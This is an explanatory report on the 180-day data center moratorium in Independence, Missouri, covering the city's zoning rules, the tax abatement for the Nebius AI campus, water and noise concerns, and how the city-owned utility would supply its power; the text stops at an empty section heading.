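# The 180-day data center moratorium in Independence, Missouri (July 2026)

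## How Independence regulated data centers before the pause

On July 6, 2026, the city council of Independence, Missouri, a city of about 120,000 people near Kansas City, voted to stop taking new applications for data centers and battery energy storage systems (BESS) for 180 days. The city wanted time to review its zoning, building, fire and business licensing rules, according to its *Data Center BESS Moratorium FAQs*. The city's *City Council Approves Temporary Moratorium* says the pause did not apply to projects that companies had already submitted, including the 400-acre AI campus of the Dutch company Nebius.

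A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for uses such as email, photographs, streaming video, search engines and AI models. The computers need steady temperatures and uninterrupted power, so the building also has cooling equipment, batteries and backup power. Engineers measure a data center's size by the power it can draw at one time, in megawatts (MW). Very large data centers, called hyperscale, usually draw hundreds of megawatts. The Nebius campus would draw about 800 MW, enough for 400,000 Independence homes by the city's estimate, according to *Independence gives billions in tax breaks for a massive data center* (2026) from KCUR, Kansas City's public radio station.

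### Who decides

The Independence city council has seven voting members, who are the mayor and six others elected from districts or at large. A city manager runs the staff and designates the Community Development Director, who administers the zoning rules. The appointed Planning Commission holds the first public hearing on zoning changes and on permits that need a council vote. It then sends a recommendation to the council, which may adopt, change or reject it, or return it for more work.

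The city also owns its water and sewer utilities and its electric utility, Independence Power and Light (IPL). A company that wants to build a large data center therefore deals with the city as both a supplier and a regulator, and its power contract may need a council vote even if the building does not.

### Two routes to a building permit

The zoning rules are in Chapter 14 of the city code, the Unified Development Ordinance (UDO), which divides the city into districts and lists in tables what owners may do with land in each. The City of Independence's *Base Zoning Districts* defines the letters in these tables. P means the owner may proceed as of right if the project meets the city's general standards. C means the same, but the project must also meet extra standards for that use. S means the owner needs a special use permit. The code prohibits any use that is marked with a dash or missing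 from the table.

Nebius took the by-right route because its land already had industrial and business park zoning, which allowed data centers. The City of Independence's *Nebius Data Center FAQs* says the city planned to review the site plans, engineering and building permits "administratively", which in practice means staff decide.

Under the usual steps in the City of Independence's *Review and Approval Procedures*, the owner can meet city staff to go over the rules before filing a site plan that shows the buildings, driveways, drainage, lighting and landscaping. A staff committee comments on the plan. The Community Development Director may approve it if the applicant presents "clear and convincing evidence" that it meets the code. There are four tests: the plan complies with city standards and policies, the district allows the use, vehicles can move safely in and out, and pedestrians can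 move safely on the site. The tests don't cover whether the city needs the use or whether it suits the neighborhood. The approval expires if the owner doesn't apply for a building permit within 12 months.

The city publishes information about the application, and if the project lies within 185 feet of residential zoning, the applicant must write to the owners within that distance and hold a neighborhood meeting. The meeting is meant to inform them. Anyone who wants to overturn the director's decision has 15 days to appeal to the Planning Commission, but under the site plan rules, only the applicant can then appeal to the council.

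A special use permit works differently. In *Case #22-200-09*, a construction firm requested one to build a tunnel car wash at 4121 South Little Blue Parkway, a few miles from the future Nebius site. Applicants must meet with city staff before filing and supply a certified list of property owners within 185 feet. At least 15 days before the Planning Commission's hearing, the applicant mails those owners a notice and posts a sign on the land, and the city publishes a notice in a local newspaper. After the commission makes its recommendation, the council holds its own hearing, limited to evidence that was not available at the first one.

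Both bodies must weigh eleven factors, including the character of the neighborhood, the load on public facilities, the risk of noise and pollution, harm to other people's enjoyment of their property, and how much the community needs the use. The council can attach conditions to a special use permit or refuse it. After a refusal, the owner must wait a year before applying for much the same thing again. An owner who gets the permit has 12 months to obtain a building permit. The council can still revoke the special use permit after a hearing if the owner breaks its conditions.

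Applying to build by right costs about the same as applying for a special use permit. The City of Independence's *Planning & Zoning Application Guide* (2023) lists a maximum site plan fee of $1,600, for sites over 20 acres, and a special use permit for the same land costs $1,500. An applicant who builds by right avoids two hearings and the chance that the council will refuse.

### How data centers came to be allowed by right

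Two separate decisions put data centers on the easier route. One gave the land along Little Blue Parkway industrial and business park zoning, and the other changed the text of the code.

The city's interest in industry on that land is old. By the city's own timeline, its comprehensive plan marked the area for industrial development in 1968 and did so again in 1993. The zoning did not follow straight away. In 2007 the council rezoned the area for mixed use, and between 2008 and 2013 the parkway itself went in. Then in 2022 the council changed the zoning to business park and industrial for NorthPoint Development, a Kansas City company that was planning an industrial park of about 1,200 acres called EastGate. (KCUR's *Independence makes deal for $1 billion industrial park* (2022) described the earlier zoning as residential. The city's timeline is the more detailed account, and a mixed-use district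 can include housing, so the two may not be far apart.)

In 2022, residents had weeks to comment before the deal. Most of the opposition came from people living nearby who worried about traffic and losing green space. It had some effect, as the city said that NorthPoint's plan dropped some buildings to make room for open space, wetlands, and lakes with trail extensions. The residents were debating, though, a park of about 20 buildings that would take 20 to 30 years to fill. NorthPoint had signed no tenants, and the first prospect that Mayor Rory Rowland mentioned was a distribution operation for a maker of ammunition boxes.

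The change to the text came two years later, in Ordinance 19550. The Planning Commission held a hearing on April 9, 2024 and backed the amendment 5-0. The council held its own hearing on May 20 and passed it the same day. The City of Independence's *An Ordinance Amending the Unified Development Ordinance* (2024) is about as short as such a document can be. It amends the section of the code on uses in industrial districts, and the only use it lists is "Data Processing and Hosting", the code's name for data centers. The table has a column for each of three districts:

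- B-P/PUD, a business park for low-impact employers in a campus-like setting
- I-1, for service industry of low to moderate impact
- I-2, for high-impact industry

The ordinance's title mentions data center use only in I-1, so the I-1 entry is the one the council set out to change. The ordinance kept the existing definition of a data center and added no standards for noise, water or power.

The ordinance changed a letter in a table, and its wording doesn't describe the change. Judging from later events, the council most likely made data centers a by-right use in I-1, where they had previously needed a special use permit or had not been allowed at all. By early 2026 the city was treating a data center on EastGate's industrial and business park land as a matter for staff, which it could not have done if the table had required a special use permit. When the council discussed a moratorium on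 June 22, 2026, one option was to move data centers from by-right use to special use permits, according to the summary in *Study Session 6/22/26* (2026) from Govly, a service that tracks government business. The evidence is good for where the rules stood in 2026 but weaker for how much this ordinance contributed to them, because the council amended the same section four more times between August 2024 and June 2025.

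The council's reasons are also unclear. The ordinance gives only a stock explanation, that "policy issues to be addressed were discovered" after the city adopted the UDO in 2009. It names no company, and Nebius did not buy its land until December 2025, about 19 months later. The request formally came from inside city government, because only the council, the Planning Commission or the Community Development Director can file an amendment to the UDO's text.

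### What was left to object to

The council left the definition of the use unchanged, and it turned out to matter as much as the letter in the table. The City of Independence's *Terminology and Measurements* defines data processing and hosting as any establishment that provides "infrastructure for hosting or data processing services", and gives web hosting, streaming and shared mainframe computers as examples. The definition sets no threshold for floor area, electricity or water, so a firm with a few rooms of servers counted as the same use as a hyperscale campus, and any district that allowed one by right also allowed the other.

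Buildings in the business park district could not exceed five stories or 65 feet, hard surfaces could cover no more than 60 percent of a lot, and floor area could not exceed a quarter of the lot's area. On a 400-acre site, which is about 17.4 million square feet, the floor area limit would allow about 4.36 million square feet, well above the published figures of 2.1 to 2.5 million for the Nebius campus.

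A project in the business park district could still have had to return to the council, because land there is a planned unit development (PUD). The council approves a PUD's preliminary development plan along with the rezoning. Staff can approve the final plans afterward, but a "major change" requires a new preliminary plan, with new hearings before the commission and the council. Major changes include raising a building by more than five feet and adding more than 10 percent to the nonresidential floor area, although the code also classes increases of up to 25 percent as minor. A data center that departed far enough from NorthPoint's 2022 plan might therefore have needed a council vote on its layout, even if not on its use. The city's account of the Nebius project mentions no new preliminary plan, but it lists unspecified "additional City Council approvals" among the steps to come.

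Under by-right zoning, the public argument happens earlier, when the city writes the rule. This can reasonably be defended, because an owner who buys industrial land knows in advance how it can be used, and neighbors can fight the rezoning. If the owners of 30 percent of the land within 185 feet sign a protest petition, the rezoning needs two-thirds of the whole council, or five of seven votes, to pass. But in Independence the rezoning came three years before Nebius bought the site, and the people at those hearings were thinking about trucks and trees. The 2024 amendment did concern data centers, and it had two public hearings. However, it didn't apply to a particular site, so there were no neighbors within 185 feet to notify by mail. A resident would have had to spot the notice in the newspaper and guess what the amendment might lead to.

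KCUR's *Independence may give tax breaks to a massive AI data center* (2026) reports that Dawn Hahnfeld, who lives a couple of hundred feet from the Nebius site, learned of the project when her husband talked to the heavy equipment operators who had come to grade the land. By then Nebius owned the land and had the zoning it needed. The city had discussed some of the arrangements in closed session, which it said was lawful and protected its bargaining position while it negotiated over power. It had also discussed the project at public study sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, and there was an open house in January, but none of these meetings presented a zoning decision to the public.

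The council's first votes on the project were about electricity. It approved a $2 billion plan to reopen and expand a closed power plant and, in January 2026, the arrangement under which Nebius would buy power. Residents could in principle have contested those votes, but the tax incentives were the first decision that opponents organized in time to contest. They knew they could not block the project through zoning, but reasoned that Nebius might go elsewhere if the council refused the tax breaks. On March 2, 2026, after more than 45 people had spoken against the project, the council approved the incentives 5-2. Rowland and Brice Stewart, the member for the district, voted no.

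Refusing the incentives would not have changed the rules for the next applicant. By that summer, a second developer, Patmos, had emerged. "The same zoning that allowed for Nebius will allow for Patmos," Daniel Moorehead, a leader of the residents' coalition, told the television reporter Ledonne in *Independence looks to add more regulations, guidelines for future data center development*. He said it would also allow any other data center that wanted to come. Removing data centers from the by-right list required another amendment to the text of the UDO, with hearings before the Planning Commission and the council.

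## The Nebius campus and its tax agreement

The July moratorium did not affect the Nebius project. Nebius, a Nasdaq-listed company based in Amsterdam, sells cloud computing for AI to customers including Microsoft and Meta. It completed its purchase of 398 acres northeast of Little Blue Parkway and Missouri Highway 78 on December 5, 2025, according to the City of Independence's *Eastgate Development Update* (2025), the slides for a council study session three days later. The company calls the campus an "AI factory", and when the council approved the tax agreement in March, Nebius (2026) said it would be its largest campus in the United States.

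Nebius held its groundbreaking ceremony on May 12, 2026, months after earth-moving crews arrived on the site. That day, Nebius (2026) said the project would create about 1,200 construction jobs, mostly for local union members, and 130 permanent jobs. The city puts the number of permanent jobs at 125. These would pay $60,000 to $120,000 a year, according to KCUR's *Independence to vote on $6 billion tax break* (2026). Construction would proceed in phases over three to five years.

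### Why the published figures differ

In December 2025 the city expected the campus to have up to ten buildings. *Data Center FAQs*, an early version of the city's page on the project, gives the same number, but the current version gives up to four. Four is probably the number of main computer buildings, because both versions list water needs per "200 MW building" and the city is planning for 800 MW. The ten may have come from an earlier layout or included smaller structures. The floor area has changed less, from 2.5 million square feet in the December slides to 2.1 million in the tax documents.

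The published costs differ by a factor of more than 20. The lower figure, $6.6 billion, covers the land, site work and buildings. The higher figure, $150.6 billion, adds all the equipment Nebius might install over 20 years. KCUR reported a plan to spend $4 billion on equipment in 2027 and more than $10.6 billion a year from 2028 through 2030, which comes to about $36 billion. Nebius expects to replace its chips every five years, and four rounds of that spending would total roughly $143 billion, close to the $144 billion the plan allows for equipment. The higher figure therefore seems to cover building the campus once and equipping it four times. The property on the site at any one time would have cost closer to $43 billion.

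KCUR reported $6.26 billion in tax breaks, the only reported number that fits the city's other figures. Ingram's (2026), a Kansas City business magazine, and Ledonne's *Independence approves hyperscale AI data center, issues $150 billion in bonds* both reported $6.6 billion, which is most likely the construction cost.

### How the agreement works

Missouri cities cannot simply waive a company's property tax under Chapter 100, the state law that Independence used. They take ownership of the property instead. The City of Independence describes the usual steps, which for Nebius run as follows:

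1. Nebius transfers title to the land, buildings and equipment to the city.
2. The city issues revenue bonds to cover the cost of the project, and Nebius buys them.
3. The city leases the property back to Nebius. The rent equals the principal and interest due on the bonds.
4. Because the city holds the title, no property tax falls due. The company can also avoid sales tax on construction materials.
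5. Nebius makes payments in lieu of taxes (PILOTs), which replace a part of the missing tax.
6. Once Nebius has paid off the bonds, it takes the title back.

Nebius is both the tenant and the bondholder, so the rent it pays comes back to it as bond payments. The council authorized $150.6 billion in bonds, but the city isn't borrowing or spending that money. The figure caps the value of the property that can pass through the arrangement before the abatement ends in December 2046.

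Residents had reason to ask who would be liable. The television reporter Palmer recalls in *Independence residents seek assurances city won't be on hook for data center* that Independence once guaranteed $90 million in bonds for a shopping development around a Bass Pro Shops store. Sales there fell well short of projections, and the city will be repaying millions for at least another 20 years. The city made no such guarantee for Nebius, so it would not owe the balance on the bonds if the company went bankrupt. It would still hold title to the property, though five-year-old chips might have little resale value. The city could also lose revenue it had come to count on.

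### What the abatement is worth

Officials and reporters describe the deal as a 90 percent tax abatement worth $6.26 billion over 20 years. Nebius promises to pay "over $650 million". In a cost-benefit analysis for the city, the law firm Gilmore Bell estimated the full tax at $6.9 billion and the payments in lieu of taxes at $651.5 million, so the abatement is about 90.6 percent.

The gap of about $45 million comes mainly from the buildings. Nebius pays a flat 10 percent of the normal tax on equipment. On buildings, it pays 14 cents per square foot for 12 years, and the rate then climbs to $1.04 in year 20. The investment and PILOT figures in the table are KCUR's. The full tax on each kind of property is calculated from those figures, so it is approximate.

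| | Land and buildings | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned investment | $6.6 billion | $144 billion | $150.6 billion |
| Full tax over 20 years | about $0.5 billion | about $6.4 billion | $6.9 billion |
| PILOTs over 20 years | $11.5 million | $640 million | $651.5 million |
| Share of the tax that Nebius pays | about 2% | 10% | 9.4% |

For most of the first decade, Nebius would pay about $303,000 a year on buildings that would otherwise owe about $25 million. About 98 percent of the PILOT money depends on the company buying equipment and continuing to replace it. If chips become cheaper or Nebius keeps them longer, the payments shrink.

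Dividing $6.26 billion by 130 permanent jobs gives about $48 million per job, or $2.4 million per job per year over 20 years. That is 20 times the top salary. The true subsidy is probably somewhat larger, because the $6.26 billion appears to cover only property tax. Missouri also exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on construction materials, equipment and utilities for up to 15 years, according to The Kansas City Defender's *Independence Residents Fight a $6.6 Billion Data Center*.

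Supporters reply that most of the $6.26 billion would never have existed without the campus. The city collects about $2,200 a year in tax on the land, and the analysis estimated that it would collect less than $55,000 over 20 years if the land stayed undeveloped. David Martin, an attorney who advised the city, told the council that it would be giving up that tax in return for a PILOT of $32 million a year at full build-out. On this view, the abatement per job is meaningless because the city is not paying it out of money it has.

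### Whether Nebius needed it

That reply is right if Nebius would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Mayor Rory Rowland asked the company about this on February 23. Its attorney, Mark Coulter, read a prepared answer saying that without abatements it was "unlikely the project would proceed at the same level of investment, if at all". Coulter said that lenders finance such projects against future earnings, that companies cannot finance taxes the same way, and that the tax code was not designed for so much expensive property in one place. When Rowland pressed him, he agreed that the project would not be financially feasible without the abatement.

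The company had an obvious interest in giving that answer, and even the prepared text allowed for a smaller project. By then Nebius had bought the land and signed a power contract, perhaps because it could do without the abatement or because it was confident of getting one. Although the abatement equals only about 4 percent of the planned $150.6 billion, it is still $6 billion that a competing city could have offered to forgo.

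Comparing the campus with empty land also somewhat overstates the advantage supporters claim. NorthPoint had planned an industrial park there, so 398 acres of it probably would not have stayed vacant for 20 years. But a few warehouses would have paid far less than $32 million a year, so a better baseline would reduce that advantage without eliminating it.

A better objection is that the council had more than two choices. At the February 16 hearing, one resident proposed a 75 percent abatement, and another thought even 50 percent was too much. KCUR reported that Good Jobs First, a nonprofit that campaigns for accountability in business subsidies, wrote to the council that the city controlled valuable assets and should bargain with them. It suggested a smaller and shorter abatement, granting tax breaks only after the company meets its commitments, and excluding some of the equipment from the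 abatement. According to the city's projections, a flat 75 percent abatement would have raised about $1.7 billion over 20 years, over $1 billion more than the agreement.

Martin responded to the 75 percent proposal by comparing the Nebius deal with Google's Project Mica in Kansas City, which has a 75 percent abatement for 25 years. He calculated that Nebius would pay about 3.5 percent more under its own deal than under one like Google's. That figure can be right only if it includes the five years after the Nebius abatement ends, when Nebius would owe the full tax and Google would still pay a quarter. It therefore assumes that in the late 2040s Nebius will still be in Independence and buying new equipment, and will not have obtained another abatement.

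### Who gets the money

When the city announced the project in December, it estimated that PILOTs would bring $35 million to $55 million a year "to the City". Under the final projections, the city government would receive about $140,000 a year, less than half of one percent of the total. PILOTs go to the same bodies as property tax, in proportion to their tax rates, and in Independence most of the money goes to schools. Over 20 years, the Independence School District would receive $463.4 million and the Fort Osage School District $62.7 million, together about 81 percent of the total. Jackson County would receive $54.7 million and the library system $30.7 million. The city's share would consist of $885,000 plus $1.9 million from a surtax for services and capital improvements.

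The city expects to earn its money from the campus by selling it electricity and water. The general fund receives 9.8 percent of the revenue of the city-owned utilities, and Interim City Manager Lisa Reynolds estimated that Nebius would add $30 million a year at full build-out. To produce that amount, the company's utility bills would have to exceed $300 million a year. The $30 million equals more than a third of the general fund, which stood at just under $85 million. Ledonne attributes the $30 million to the PILOTs, which seems to merge two separate revenue streams. They carry different risks, because the PILOTs depend on how much equipment Nebius owns and the utility revenue depends on how much power it uses.

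### The vote on March 2

The council approved the agreement 5-2 at the end of a meeting that lasted more than five hours. Palmer reports in *Independence bets on hyperscale Nebius data center to bolster tax revenue* that 49 of the 67 speakers opposed it. Brice Stewart and Rowland voted against it. Stewart had publicly committed to voting no, but Rowland had previously supported the project. KCUR reported in February that Rowland told a meeting of about 200 residents that he had started out skeptical but now favored the project for its long-term benefits to the city.

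Supporters pointed first to the city's decline. Independence had relied on sales tax from its shopping districts, and it lost revenue as people moved their spending online. It cut bus routes, closed its water park and put off repairs to its buildings. Paul Post, who has lived there for 46 years, told Palmer that the city had to find tax revenue somewhere else. Construction unions wanted the work, as Ralph Oropeza, who heads the regional building trades council, argued in Palmer's *'Once-in-a-lifetime' win*. The Independence School District endorsed the project, and Martin said that none of the bodies that would forgo tax had objected. This is fairly strong evidence that the schools thought the abatement was better than the likely alternative, but weaker evidence that they could not have gotten more.

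Opponents disputed the bargain and whether the city could enforce it. Bridget McCandless, a council member who was running for mayor, said the agreement protected the city and that she had to consider all 120,000 residents. The protections are real but somewhat lenient. Nebius must invest at least $11.9 billion in equipment by September 30, 2030 and $3.1 billion in real property a year later, or its PILOTs rise in proportion to the shortfall. The equipment minimum is about a third of what the company plans to have spent by then, and the real property minimum is less than half of the $6.6 billion. Nebius could therefore meet every target and still pay far less than the $651.5 million. If construction stops for 90 days in a row, or operations for 180, the company owes PILOTs equal to the full tax.

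Daniel Moorehead, who works in information technology and lives on Bly Road beside the site, doubted that the windfall would come at all, because most companies he knew of were struggling to find a return on their AI spending. The agreement's clause restoring the full tax addresses only part of this concern, because a collapse in demand for AI computing might leave Nebius unable to pay.

Opponents then tried to put the tax breaks on the ballot, but a judge ruled for the city (Palmer, *Court rules in favor of Independence*). In August 2026 the Independence G.U.A.R.D. Alliance, the residents' coalition, sued to halt construction (Weakley, 2026, *Independence Guard Alliance files lawsuit to halt construction of Independence data center*). The court set an October 22 hearing on a temporary restraining order and the defendants' motion to dismiss (Peters, 2026, *Hearing set for October 22 on temporary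 restraining order*).

### Water

Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, but Nebius plans a closed loop that circulates the same fluid through sealed pipes. The city expects each 200 MW building to need a one-time fill of about 1 million gallons, down from an earlier estimate of 1.4 million, and about 20 percent of that to be replaced each year. It also expects the campus to use 400,000 to 640,000 gallons a year for "staff and process support". The city's estimate of 1,753 gallons a day is the upper figure divided by 365.

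The Kansas City Defender pointed out that this daily figure omits the replenishment. At the campus's full potential of 1.2 gigawatts, the Defender calculated, the loops would hold 6 million gallons and need 1.2 million a year, or more than 3,200 gallons a day. The criticism looks correct, since the city lists the two uses separately, and adding them together gives about 5,000 gallons a day. (For the 800 MW campus, the sum is about 3,900.)

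The corrected figure is still small. The city's largest retail customer uses 162,542 gallons a day, over 30 times as much, and the main treatment plant produces an average of 28 million gallons a day. Filling the loops of all four buildings would take about a seventh of one day's production, spread over several years. Water use is therefore a weak objection to the campus itself. The Defender argued more persuasively that closed loops generally need more electricity than evaporative cooling, so some of the water use may shift to the power plant. It cited a 2025 analysis by the Uptime Institute, a data center research group, which found that the amount of extra electricity varies widely with climate and design.

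### Noise and the neighbors

The online petition *Stop the Massive Nebius Data Center in Independence, MO* warns of constant low-frequency noise. Nebius says on its project page that it will use low-noise fans and put the loudest equipment in the middle of the site, away from homes and behind sound-absorbing walls 12 or 15 feet high. It expects each building to have two backup generators inside sound enclosures. The company says a sound study in spring 2026 showed that the site would comply with the city's noise limits.

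The council did not have all of this when it voted. A drawing published by The Beacon (2026) shows that the site plan in the council's papers left the sound wall as a "final solution to be determined in future". McCandless had called the mayor of Mäntsälä, Finland, where Nebius already runs a data center, and heard that there had been no noise complaints, though she acknowledged that the difference in scale limited the comparison. WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center* reports that residents of Vineland, New Jersey, have protested over noise and emissions at a data center that another developer is building for Nebius. That site was still under construction, so the protests are better evidence of what neighbors fear than of how a finished campus sounds. The noise in Independence can only be properly tested by measuring it at the property line once the first building is running.

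The city mostly points to its existing rules to address other local effects. Outdoor lights must have shields to limit spillover. Ponds must hold the runoff from roofs and parking lots, and they will not receive industrial wastewater. Nebius offers conservation programs for wildlife, including the bald eagles that nest near the Little Blue River, as part of a community benefits plan. The plan also includes AI classes for schools, apprenticeships, equipment for police and firefighters, and a panel of residents and business owners to discuss the project. By May the company had paid off school meal debt in both districts and reached an initial agreement with Metropolitan Community College. But the city's contracts do not make the plan binding or guarantee local hiring.

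Moorehead and his wife, Charity, moved to five acres on Bly Road in 2022 with their four children. They told the Defender that they would not want to stay beside a data center and doubted that they could sell. The city's FAQ does not address this objection, and the agreement provides no help specifically for households in that position. The PILOTs go to public bodies, and the benefits plan pays for programs open to the whole city.

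Assistant City Manager Charlie Dissell said the city can withdraw the abatement if the campus breaks city rules. That is a serious threat with $6.26 billion at stake, but Martin noted that the project would already exist by the time the city acted on it. The city may also be reluctant to act over something like fan noise, because it expected this customer to bring in $30 million a year.

Nebius expects to be a "minor source" of air pollution, but that covers only emissions from its own site. Most of the campus's electricity would come from another company's gas turbines on the grounds of the city's retired Blue Valley power plant, and their emissions are not included.

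## Where the electricity would come from

The city owns Independence Power and Light (IPL), so the council has a direct say in how the Nebius campus gets its power. IPL has roughly 60,000 customers, according to the City of Independence. In mid-2025 the council explored handing the utility to a separate nine-member board. That would require a change to the city charter and a public vote, according to *Consensus on new utility board emerges* by Indy Energy, a local group that follows IPL.

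IPL also has to follow the rules of the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the regional grid and its wholesale electricity market. SPP requires each utility to have more generating capacity than its customers use at peak demand, so that the grid can cope with a broken plant or a severe storm. Utilities can own this capacity or buy it under contract. The required margin used to be 15 percent all year. The American Public Power Association's *SPP Board Approves New Planning Reserve Margins* gives the new figures as 16 percent in summer, starting in 2026, and 36 percent in winter, starting in 2026/27. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *SPP Status Update* (2026) lists IPL among the Missouri utilities subject to the requirement. IPL therefore has to secure enough capacity before it connects an 800 MW customer, and can't just buy the electricity from the market day by day.

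### What IPL had before Nebius

IPL's generators were already aging when Nebius arrived. The utility closed its Blue Valley plant in 2020, five years after converting Unit 3 from coal to natural gas, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Blue Valley Power Plant*. KCUR (2022) reported that the city's other turbines were getting old and that the city had put off replacing them for years. The council then voted 4-3 to pursue a $69.4 million purchase of gas turbines, but by that June Indy Energy called the project "effectively dead". By Indy Energy's count, IPL also owed about $500 million in debt and other obligations in 2021, which helps explain why a privately financed plant appealed to the city.

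Assistant City Manager Charlie Dissell said Independence had already lost many projects it competed for in the Little Blue Valley because it did not have enough power, as Palmer reports in *Independence officials charged up for Dutch AI company's data-center project*.

According to Palmer's *Could Independence data center raise residential rates?*, the city now generates about 270 MW, and the campus would need roughly triple that. IPL Director Joe Hegendeffer told Palmer that 90 percent of the utility's customers are residential and that they use half of its electricity. The city's estimate that 800 MW would supply 400,000 homes works out to 2 kilowatts per home. At that rate, IPL's roughly 54,000 residential customers use about 108 MW, and the whole city uses about 216 MW. This is a rough estimate, and the summer peak may well be higher, but the campus would probably use three or four times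 as much electricity as the rest of Independence.

### The plan for Blue Valley

A private company, Independence Power Partners (IPP), would build the new plant on about 91 acres of the Blue Valley site, which it would lease from the city. IPP is a joint venture between United Energy Trading, an oil and gas company, and Exigent Energy, an energy management firm, according to MetroWire Media's *Independence, Mo. set to rebuild historic power plant*. The old plant could generate about 90 MW.

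IPP would own and run the new plant and sell its output to IPL under a power purchase agreement. IPL would resell the electricity to Nebius under an energy service agreement. The council reviewed both agreements in closed session on November 17, 2025 and authorized them a week later, according to the City of Independence's December 2025 slides. The city signed them on December 5, the day Nebius bought its land and three days before the public study session. The council voted on power for Nebius in January 2026, after the city had signed the main contracts.

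The construction would have two phases, both fueled by natural gas:

1. Phase 1 consists of 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 225 MW.
2. Phase 2 adds a larger gas turbine and uses its exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, which gets more electricity out of the same fuel. This would bring the total to about 800 MW.

Phase 2 would supply about 575 MW from one gas turbine and a steam turbine that depends on it. A single fault could cut off twice as much power as the city now generates, and IPL would have to replace that power from the grid.

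On December 1, 2025, the council unanimously approved the plan, including $2 billion in Chapter 100 bonds, for which IPP is liable. IPP pays no property tax on the plant. The city reasoned that IPP would have added any tax to the price it charged IPL. But IPL passes that price on to Nebius, so the abatement mainly benefits Nebius, not the utility's other customers. It amounts to a second tax break for the campus, after the one the council approved in March.

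### How 800 MW becomes 1,100

The city's current FAQ lists 800 MW for the campus and another 300 MW of reserve capacity that SPP requires. The 300 MW is probably based on SPP's winter reserve margin, since 36 percent of 800 MW is 288 MW. The 16 percent summer margin would require only 128 MW.

It is less clear who would provide the reserve. The December slides describe a plant of about 800 MW, which would have nothing to spare with the campus at full load. An older version of the FAQ describes about 1,100 MW, enough for both the campus and the reserve. A construction trade listing from ConstructConnect (2026) describes the extra 300 MW as a possible future expansion. If IPP builds only 800 MW, IPL will have to find the other 300 MW elsewhere, and there may not be much to buy. The Missouri utilities in SPP had a combined surplus of only 595 MW for summer 2026, according to the Missouri Public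 Service Commission.

The city and Nebius have also published different timetables. The table lists them from oldest to newest.

| Document | First stage | Full supply | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of Independence slides, December 2025 | 225 MW | about 800 MW | none for the plant |
| City of Independence FAQ, before February 16, 2026 | 250 MW | about 1,100 MW | October 2027 and December 2029 |
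| City of Independence FAQ, after March 2, 2026 | 200 MW | 800 MW plus 300 MW of reserve | none |
| Nebius project page, after construction of the campus began | "initial power", no amount given | additional power, subject to a study | second half of 2026 and early 2029 |

The first-stage figures probably differ because 200 MW is the power the plant would deliver to Nebius, while 225 or 250 MW is the capacity IPP would install. Neither capacity is quite enough under the winter rule, which requires 272 MW of capacity for 200 MW of demand.

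Nebius expects its first power roughly 9 to 15 months before the older FAQ's date for Phase 1, so the first power has to come from another source. MetroWire Media reported that the city was negotiating four contracts with outside suppliers, including NextEra Energy and Evergy, to buy electricity starting in mid-2026 and pass the cost on to Nebius. For the later supply, the company's page mentions a study, a weaker commitment than the older FAQ's completion date. In December 2025, Palmer reported that the plant and campus would be finished in 2030 or 2031.

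Nebius is also considering generating power on its own site for a future phase. The 1.2 gigawatts it announced is 400 megawatts more than the IPL plan covers. If Nebius makes up the difference by burning gas on site, the site may not be the "minor source" of air pollution that Nebius expects.

### Would other customers pay?

Hegendeffer told Palmer that protecting residents was the top priority in every conversation about the project. The contracts cover the routine risks well. Nebius pays each month's bill in advance, and IPL corrects it at the end of the month for actual use. The price includes the full cost of serving the campus, even if costs later rise or the wholesale market swings. Dissell said Nebius must pay for the power even if it doesn't take it. He contrasted this with cities that agreed to fixed payments early in the data center boom and lost out as costs rose. IPL also owes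 Nebius nothing if SPP orders the campus to use less power during a grid emergency.

These terms help only while Nebius can pay. IPL's agreement with IPP has an initial term of 20 years, and if Nebius went bankrupt or left, IPL could still owe IPP for the power. The city therefore requires a performance guarantee from Nebius. Hegendeffer compared it to an insurance policy on a car loan and said the money would "help pay for the power plant".

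Neither the slides nor the FAQs give the size of the guarantee, which determines whether it would help enough. A guarantee worth one year of Nebius's utility bills, or more than $300 million based on the city's revenue projections, would cover only a small part of a 20-year commitment. If Nebius left, IPL could resell the power, perhaps at a good price if capacity were still scarce, but Nebius might leave because demand from data centers had collapsed generally.

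The length of the Nebius contract also matters, but the December slides describe it only as "a defined period". In Kansas, new Evergy customers that need 75 MW or more must sign up for at least 12 years, plus up to five years to build up their use, according to the Kansas Corporation Commission. If Nebius had a 17-year contract in Independence, IPL could be left with three years of payments to IPP and no matching customer. Consumer advocates, environmental groups and the data center industry helped negotiate the Kansas terms, whereas Independence negotiated its contracts in private.

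IPP could also fail to deliver. If the plant is late, IPP must still meet SPP's energy and capacity requirements. But the slides list a financial guarantee only from Nebius, and SPP's requirement applies to IPL. If the joint venture ran out of money, IPL would have to find the capacity itself and try to recover the cost. Both contracts excuse delays caused by events such as natural disasters, which protects the city but may also protect IPP and Nebius.

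The FAQ says the city can renegotiate or cancel Phase 2 if costs exceed projections. The slides limit this right to transmission costs, the cost of the lines and grid upgrades that carry the power, so an overrun on the plant itself might not count. The right is also most useful before Nebius builds the later parts of the campus. After that, canceling would leave the company with a quarter of the power it needs and the city without most of the revenue it expects.

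No contract with Nebius can fully protect other customers from higher regional prices, because they depend on the same wholesale market and a large new buyer can push prices up. The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The Beacon (2026) reported that officials in Wyandotte County, Kansas, were promising stable rates while considering three data centers that would use about 1,000 MW. It found that similar promises had failed in Virginia, Georgia and other states, with projected increases for residents of up to 25 percent by 2030.

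*Have data centers raised your electric bill?* (2026) finds instead that data centers modestly lowered average US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024, even after a statistical adjustment for the possibility that they choose places with cheap power. Doubling data center capacity reduced residential prices by about 4 percent. These results are better evidence of past effects than projections are, but they are a weaker guide to Independence, where one customer would dwarf the existing system and the utility would have to secure new capacity for it.

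Hegendeffer hopes the campus will hold rates down by the same mechanism, because a utility with more sales can spread its fixed costs more widely. He told Palmer that commercial and industrial customers would go from half of IPL's load to 75 percent. Dissell put the industrial share at 80 percent. Based on the rough estimate of present demand above, the commercial and industrial share would reach 75 percent if the campus used about 216 MW, close to the first phase. At 800 MW, that share would be nearly 90 percent, and Nebius alone would account for almost four-fifths of IPL's load.

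The December slides project $35 million to $55 million a year in net revenue for IPL, or roughly $580 to $920 per existing customer. The council could use that money to avoid rate increases, but the published terms don't require it to.

### The capacity left for everyone else

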